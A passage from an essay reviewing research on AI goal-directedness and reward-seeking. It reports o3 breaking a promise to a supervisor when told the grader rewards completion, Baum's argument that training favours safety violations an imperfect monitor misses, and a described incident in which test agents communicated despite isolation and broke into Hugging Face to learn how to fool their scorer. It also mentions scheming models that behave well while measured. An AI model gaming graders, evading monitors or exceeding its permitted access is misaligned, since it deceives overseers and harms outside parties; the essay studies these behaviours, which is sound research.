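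In a more serious test, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest, and could complete its task only by breaking the promise. In one version of the documents, the grader rewarded completion and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, while in the other the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership preferred completion.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
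|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it learned anything from the documents. Learning that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour, so its honesty seems to have depended on what it thought would score well.

This is evidence against the guess about reflexes, at least for models trained as o3 was. The household robot keeps dropping socks where the basket used to be, whereas the late version of o3 changed its behaviour when it learned a new fact about what would be rewarded, which is much closer to pursuing a goal. But changing its quotation marks to suit a grader doesn't make a model a utility maximizer, and the test did not require it to take every opportunity to gain reward. Højmark and colleagues also limit their claims to the coding tasks they tested, and their measure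 does not distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else.

The effect may also not be general. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the experiment on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning.

Theory suggests that the variety of training could matter. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) gives a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking. Suppose that training consists of 10,000 attempts spread evenly over 100 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind can earn reward in about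 100 attempts, while working out what the grader rewards might help in all 10,000. An earlier essay, *Physics of RL*, reached a similar hypothesis using a toy model, in which enough variety in training can make reward-seeking reasoning dominant by the end even if it is very rare at the start.

Training can also spread traits that nobody meant to reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, arrived at the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how a trait spreads when it tends to occur with reproductive success. In reinforcement learning, high-scoring answers take the place of successful parents. If answers that score well also tend to be overconfident, training can make the model more overconfident even though the grader never checks for it. Estimates from the equation closely tracked the changes the researchers measured in language models.

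These results complicate the argument about demand. People want general-purpose systems, which gives developers a reason to train on as many kinds of task as they can. If the prediction about variety is right, such training pushes models toward seeking reward, even though buyers didn't ask for that.

They also complicate the comparison with employees. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, considers an agent that earns reward for completing a mission and loses some when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. As an invented example, suppose the agent earns 10 points for success and loses 20 if caught. It succeeds half the time if it keeps the rule and 90% of the time if it breaks it. Keeping the rule earns 5 points on average. If the monitor catches one violation in ten, breaking it earns 9 − 2 = 7. Training favours breaking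 the rule as long as the monitor catches fewer than one violation in five. Baum argues that agents trained like this can come to treat safety rules as obstacles to get round, and that more training can make them better at evading the monitor. A company that wants a rule-following employee may therefore train an agent that follows rules only when someone is checking.

### Grace's two sketches and the Hugging Face incident

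Grace sketched two ways the world might look if she was right. In the first, AI systems with many different goals spread through the economy. Some trade shares, some direct traffic, and some try to make Walmart as profitable as possible. They plan and forecast, but they behave "like someone who is trying to make Walmart profitable", without trying to optimize the universe for that goal. They rarely do anything shocking. In the second, most demand is for systems like the GPT and DALL-E of 2022, which turn an input into an output without trying to bring anything about in the world. Companies that want to avoid building agents can easily do so, training never produces an agent unexpectedly, and systems at least as agentic as humans are a small part of the economy.

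By late 2026, the sketch of an economy in which people mostly want tools looks wrong, because agents are widely used and developers train them on purpose. The sketch of many agents with limited goals looks more accurate, although agents have done shocking things.

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing agents on hacking tasks, some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that about 1,200 agents had worked out how to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 joined the attack. Many of the agents had tasks that were, by mistake, impossible to complete in the permitted way. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automatic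 scorer worked, so that they could fool it. They recognized that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined in anyway.

The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, and warn that those agents were often unreliable. They did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, so we can't confirm from the incident that reinforcement learning made the agents involved reward-seeking, although the motive METR describes is what we would expect if it had.

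Grace expected that it would be hard to say what utility function an AI system has, and that still looks right. The agents' aim, passing a test, was also narrow, as she expected. But she thought narrow systems would rarely do anything shocking, and these agents attacked another company. Her remark about training never unexpectedly producing an agent doesn't address what went wrong, because OpenAI meant to build agents but didn't mean them to pursue this aim. The change in o3 doesn't bear on her doubts about self-repair, since it came from further training and not from a model making its own preferences more consistent.

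It is hard to say which sense of "goal-directed" the incident illustrates. Soares's behaviourist wanting fits well, since the agents kept returning to the same target when something blocked them. Jenner and Treutlein's behavioural goal-directedness fits less well, because the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer in the period METR studied, and so did not reliably achieve their objective. Yet Jenner and Treutlein's argument about hard objectives closely matches the events. An impossible task is the extreme case of a hard one. It has no permitted route to success, so agents that kept searching could find only forbidden routes, some of which involved gaining access and recruiting help.

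Reward-seeking explains the agents' interest in the scorer but not everything they did. Some risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to get information for the others, which is odd for an agent that cares only about its own score. Schoen, a researcher on the o3 experiments, thinks the most important thing to understand is where the agents did not act like simple, self-interested reward-seekers. He notes that o3 was almost certainly not trained to work with other agents, while newer models presumably were.

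That suggests a reading closer to Grace's idea of a pseudo-agent. The agents gave one another assignments and often carried them out, and one researcher told METR that they had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. Perhaps many of them were acting like good teammates when nobody wanted them to work as a team. Grace counted a preference for those who predictably carry out their roles as a reason to expect something safer than a utility maximizer. In this case, though, a role learned in training may have helped the attack spread.

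## What studies of language models measure under this name

The agents that broke into Hugging Face kept returning to one aim but did not reliably achieve it, so whether they count as goal-directed depends on the definition. Researchers who try to measure goal-directedness in language models have chosen different definitions, so a high score in one study can mean something very different from a high score in another.

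### How much of its ability a model uses

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its resources and abilities to achieve a goal that somebody gives it. (The team included Rohin Shah, who had come up with the twitching robot.) Their measure compares what the model achieves with what it could achieve:

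goal-directedness = (actual result − result of random play) / (result with full use of ability − result of random play)

In an invented example, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Choosing blocks at random would give 15 cm on average, using the model's full ability would give 17 cm, and the model actually averages 16.5 cm. Its score is (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75. The score compares the model's performance with its own ability, so a model that is bad at measuring blocks can still score 1 if it uses its full ability.

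The hard part is finding out what a model could do. The researchers split each task into smaller ones and tested those separately. In the tower task, the model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading had a random error, typically about 10% of the block's height. They first asked the model only to estimate the height of one block, recorded its errors, and simulated the towers it would build if it estimated heights equally well during the larger task. In other tasks, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes while random events changed its actions or interrupted it with an excerpt from Wikipedia.

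The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 random seeds per task. Most models did not make full use of their abilities, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when estimating heights was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and continued without doing so.

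Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" slightly improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even the encouraged model fell well short of its estimated ability. The models also ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model.

These results bear on the first step of the basic case, that superhuman systems will be goal-directed, and especially on the argument from demand, because a buyer wants a model to apply all its ability to the job. They provide little evidence for or against the second step, that the outcomes such systems want will be terrible. Grace's household robot could score 1 by tidying the house as well as its reflexes allowed. The block tasks also gave the models nothing to seize, and the most extreme step a model could take toward its goal was to measure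 a block again.

Everitt and colleagues tested only goals that they stated in the prompt. A model that skimps on measurements might be pursuing another goal it picked up in training, such as finishing quickly, so a low score doesn't show that a model has no goals. They also tested models from early 2025 and left out reasoning models, which tended to make up the results of their own actions. The lack of effort they found is therefore a poor guide to how agents like those in the Hugging Face incident behave.

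### How well a goal predicts behaviour

Everitt and colleagues complain that earlier measures mixed up goal-directedness with ability. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposed one of these measures. It defines a system as goal-directed to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it is optimizing a utility function. This is a more precise version of the definition a commenter proposed in reply to Shah.

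In their example, a mouse stands between two squares, one of which contains cheese, and heads for the cheese 80% of the time. The method considers predictions that assume the mouse wants cheese and is more or less good at getting it, but that assume as little as possible otherwise. The best of these gives the direction of the cheese a probability of 80%. The score is the average logarithm of the probability this prediction gave to what the mouse did, minus the same figure for a coin toss:

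score = 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores ln 1 − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two directions, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. The complaint about ability applies here, because a mouse that badly wants cheese but has a poor sense of smell might go the right way only 80% of the time. It would then score 0.19, the same as any other mouse with that success rate.

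The measure avoids Shah's objection only if researchers restrict what the utility function can depend on. If it can depend on the system's own actions, anything that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score, including the twitching robot. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes would not be very insightful. They look instead at outcomes, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. They tried the method only in small grid worlds, so their work is more a precursor to studies of language models than evidence about them.

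A high score doesn't show that a system is a utility maximizer in the sense the second step requires, even though the definition mentions a utility function, because the score covers only the situations in which researchers observe the system. The household robot could score well in its usual surroundings, but Grace's objection is about what happens outside them.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their examples are special cases. A mouse looking for cheese in a grid that has none behaves like one that is just wandering. If a black hole will swallow the mouse whichever way it turns, we can't tell whether it wanted to go there. Researchers can avoid both problems by testing the mouse where its choices make a difference. Two mice competing for the same cheese are a harder case,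 because the best move for each depends on what it expects the other to do, which depends on what the other expects of it, and the calculation soon becomes intractable. This is a real limitation now that agents often work in large groups.

A more basic objection is that behaviour may not show how finely to describe a goal. The mouse could behave the same way in the grid whether it wants this piece of cheese or any cheese, wants it now or later, or only wants to stop being hungry. The case for risk depends on such distinctions, because an AI that wants to pass one test and an AI that wants high scores everywhere may behave alike until they get an opportunity to do more. An experiment can separate two descriptions by creating a situation in which they predict different actions, as the experiments on o3 did for pleasing graders and pleasing users. But the experimenters have to think of both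 descriptions first, and there will always be finer ones they haven't separated.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes only the relation between a system and the framework used to model it. This is right as a warning about what the scores mean, but some descriptions are still better than others, since some will keep predicting a system's behaviour in new situations and others will fail. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures may be useful in suitable settings, and propose studying how goal-directed behaviour develops in realistic simulations of many agents.

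### Looking for goals inside a model

Another approach is to look for the goal inside the system. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that this will work either, because two systems can pursue the same goal by very different internal means, and part of the goal may lie outside the system. For example, a mouse might be searching for cheese but be aware only of searching for something yellow. They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. However, goals are hard to find in raw weights, and researchers more often study activations, the numbers a network computes while it works on a particular input.

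Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, examined a model's activations as well as its behaviour. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to walk to a goal square in grids from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares. The model saw the whole grid as text and moved one step at a time. It made more mistakes in larger grids and in grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than following a habit such as preferring to go right.

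The model sometimes picked up keys it didn't need. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 attempts. After the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the now useless key in 17% of attempts. Only about 3% of its moves in these grids were mistakes, but 75% of the mistakes took it toward the key. In grids with two equally short routes, one of which passed a useless key, it picked up the key 67% of the time. The researchers conjecture that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

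Fetching the useless key is a bit like the household robot dropping socks where the basket used to be, since a habit that usually serves a purpose continues when it serves none. Fetching the key to open the door is a simple case of pursuing a means to an end, but it is weak evidence for instrumental convergence because the prompt had explained what keys and doors do.

The researchers then trained probes, small classifiers that extract information from a model's activations. Before the model began to reason about its move, the probes could identify the contents of about 70% to 75% of the squares. They located the model and the goal only roughly, but their best guesses were on average less than two steps off. On the map recovered by the probes, an average of 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal, as were 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid. So in many cases the model may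 have been heading for the goal using an inaccurate map.

This is suggestive, but with only four possible moves, some mistakes would match the map by chance. The model's moves also fitted the real grid slightly better than the recovered map, at about 87% on average. Arghal and colleagues think this may be because they had to choose a single position each for the model and the goal from a blurred map.

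The researchers also found traces of plans. After the model had reasoned, a probe could predict its next move 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Longer plans were easier to read before the reasoning, when a probe got the first five moves right 7% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. But altering the activations changed the model's choices only when the researchers altered every layer at once, so they have not shown that the map and plans they read guide the model.

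Ngo had asked which internal features of a system should count as its preferences. The probes don't answer that, because a navigation program could contain the same map without preferring any destination. But researchers can use them to distinguish a system that lacks a goal from one that pursues it with false beliefs, which matters when testing the first step of the basic case. The probes don't measure how strongly the model pursues the square.

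### Consistent and inconsistent failures

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) studies how AI systems fail. When an AI does something its makers didn't intend, it may be consistently pursuing the wrong goal, or it may be doing something different each time. The distinction is relevant to the second step of the basic case, which is about systems that pursue bad goals consistently.

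The method is to have a model attempt the same question many times, usually at least 30. Bias is the error in its average answer, and variance is how much the separate attempts differ from that average. If a model picks the same wrong answer every time, all of its error is bias. If its answers are scattered across the options, much of its error is variance. Error-incoherence is the share that comes from variance:

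error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when variance and bias both fall. Suppose an old model has a total error of 0.40, of which 25% is variance, and a new model has a total error of 0.05, of which 80% is variance. Variance has fallen from 0.10 to 0.04, and squared bias from 0.30 to 0.01. The new model has far less error and varies less between attempts, but its error-incoherence is more than three times as high.

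The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, real software problems, and questions about risky tendencies such as a survival instinct. In all of them, error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Harder questions take longer, which could alone explain the rise, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were more error-incoherent but about as accurate.

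When the researchers allowed more reasoning, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4, so making a model think longer doesn't necessarily make it more erratic. Combining several attempts at a question also reduced error-incoherence, but an agent acting in the world often can't undo its first attempt and try again.

On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed about the same or rose with model size, though the trend was noisy.

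In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks of various sizes to imitate a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance, which means they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. This is some evidence against the worry that AI systems will become competent before they acquire the right goal. But every training example moved toward the right target, whereas the argument for risk is about training that teaches a system the wrong one.

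### The dispute over "incoherence"

The paper, which came out of a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic, called this measure simply "incoherence" in its first version. RobertM, in the LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, charged that the paper and its publicity equivocated between the technical definition and the ordinary meaning of the word. Grace makes the same kind of charge about "goal-directedness".

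RobertM imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. It counts as extremely incoherent because nearly all of its error is variance, but it might still coherently pursue goals contrary to ours. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as extremely coherent. RobertM also objects that the abstract emphasized the settings in which larger models were more incoherent, although the overall results were mixed.

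One of the researchers replied that the word had caused a lot of confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The researchers had not studied how many errors a model makes, or whether the errors within a single attempt are consistent with each other. Another researcher, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, apologized for sloppy parts of the accompanying blog post but defended the paper. He argued that RobertM's imaginary model would be reassuring, because any goal it pursued against its training would probably vary from one run to the next. A secretly scheming model, he said, would consistently bring about an outcome we don't want, so its errors would show up as bias.

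That answer works only if the scheming affects the outcomes that researchers measure. Elsewhere in the discussion, RobertM described schemers that seem friendly while being measured. Such a model would answer well during the test, so its hidden goal would add nothing to the bias. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge in the revised blog post that their method needs well-defined targets, such as correct answers or software tests, and that this limits what they can say about hidden or open-ended goals.

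The revised paper uses the term "error-incoherence", and the blog post now describes its relationship with model intelligence as "inconsistent". The finding about longer reasoning stands, and Hägele and colleagues call it their most robust. Even so, inconsistent results don't imply inconsistent aims. A measure based only on the outcomes of the Hugging Face agents' attempts could make them seem erratic, although they kept to one aim. A perfect rock-paper-scissors player is also unpredictable on purpose, and one commenter on RobertM's post wrote that variety is sometimes the best policy.

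Another LessWrong post, about the reliability of AI systems on long tasks, attributes much of the dispute to "coherence" having several meanings, only one of which the paper studied. A commenter on RobertM's post suggested distinguishing two other meanings. Relative coherence is how well a system's parts work together compared with how well they could after small rearrangements. Absolute coherence is the ability to put many things together at all. Google is probably less coherent in the relative sense than when it had fewer than ten employees, but it can coordinate far more.

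Relative coherence is closer than absolute coherence to the consistent preferences of coherence arguments, since a system that lacks it wastes effort it could have saved. Absolute coherence is more directly relevant to the third step of the basic case, that AI systems will be able to take control. The commenter imagines a young civilization of orcas, which would be much safer living next to a nematode worm than next to humans, even if the worm is better organized than the humans. Error-incoherence measures neither property. A system could become much better at coordinating long projects while a growing share of its few remaining errors came from variance.
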